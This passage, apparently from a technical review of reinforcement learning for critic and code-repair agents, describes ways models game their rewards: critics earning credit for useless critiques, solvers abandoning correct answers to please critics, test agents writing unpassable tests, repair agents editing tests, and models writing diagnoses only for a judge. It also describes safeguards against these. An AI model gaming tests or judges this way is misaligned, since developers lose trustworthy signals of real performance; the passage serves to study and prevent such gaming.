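ICRL rewards the critic when the solver's next attempt succeeds, without judging whether the critique sounds right. But a useless critique gets the same reward if the solver would have succeeded anyway. The critic could also solve the problem itself and write out the solution without explaining the mistake. Comparing several critiques of the same problem reduces undeserved rewards for useless critiques, and the token weights limit how much the solver learns from a solution it couldn't have produced. Still, *Critique-RL* found that critics rewarded only through the solver's later output were often unsatisfactory.

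The solver can also go wrong by learning to change whatever a critic complains about. *ReCrit* (2026) found that the strongest version of its imitation training led a model to abandon right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones. The paper's proposed method scores these two kinds of change separately, so the model gets no credit just for changing its answer.

#### Tests that are easy to satisfy

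If a test agent were rewarded whenever the original code failed its test, it could write a test that no code passes. Tao and colleagues prevent this during training by also running the test on the developers' fix and on a collection of correct and incorrect patches. Only tests that classify all of these correctly get the full reward. The repair agent gets zero reward if it edits the tests, and 0.2 if its patch passes the chosen test but fails the full test suite.

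These safeguards require a correct repair for comparison. Tao and colleagues also trained a repair agent on generated tests, some of which were wrong. A correct patch that failed a wrong test earned 0.1, less than an incorrect patch that passed it. This agent resolved 70.9% of Verified, compared with 72.6% for the one trained on the developers' tests.

#### Checking whether the diagnosis does any work

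The best available test of whether an agent uses its diagnosis is to replace the diagnosis with a generic text of the same length and style and see whether the agent behaves differently. If the agent writes diagnoses only to satisfy a judge, the swap should make no difference. In the critique-swapping experiment described earlier, the swap removed nearly all of the benefit, so the model was using what it had written. Developers who reward diagnoses could repeat this test at intervals during training. If the judge's scores keep rising while the effect of the swap shrinks, the model is probably learning to write for the judge.
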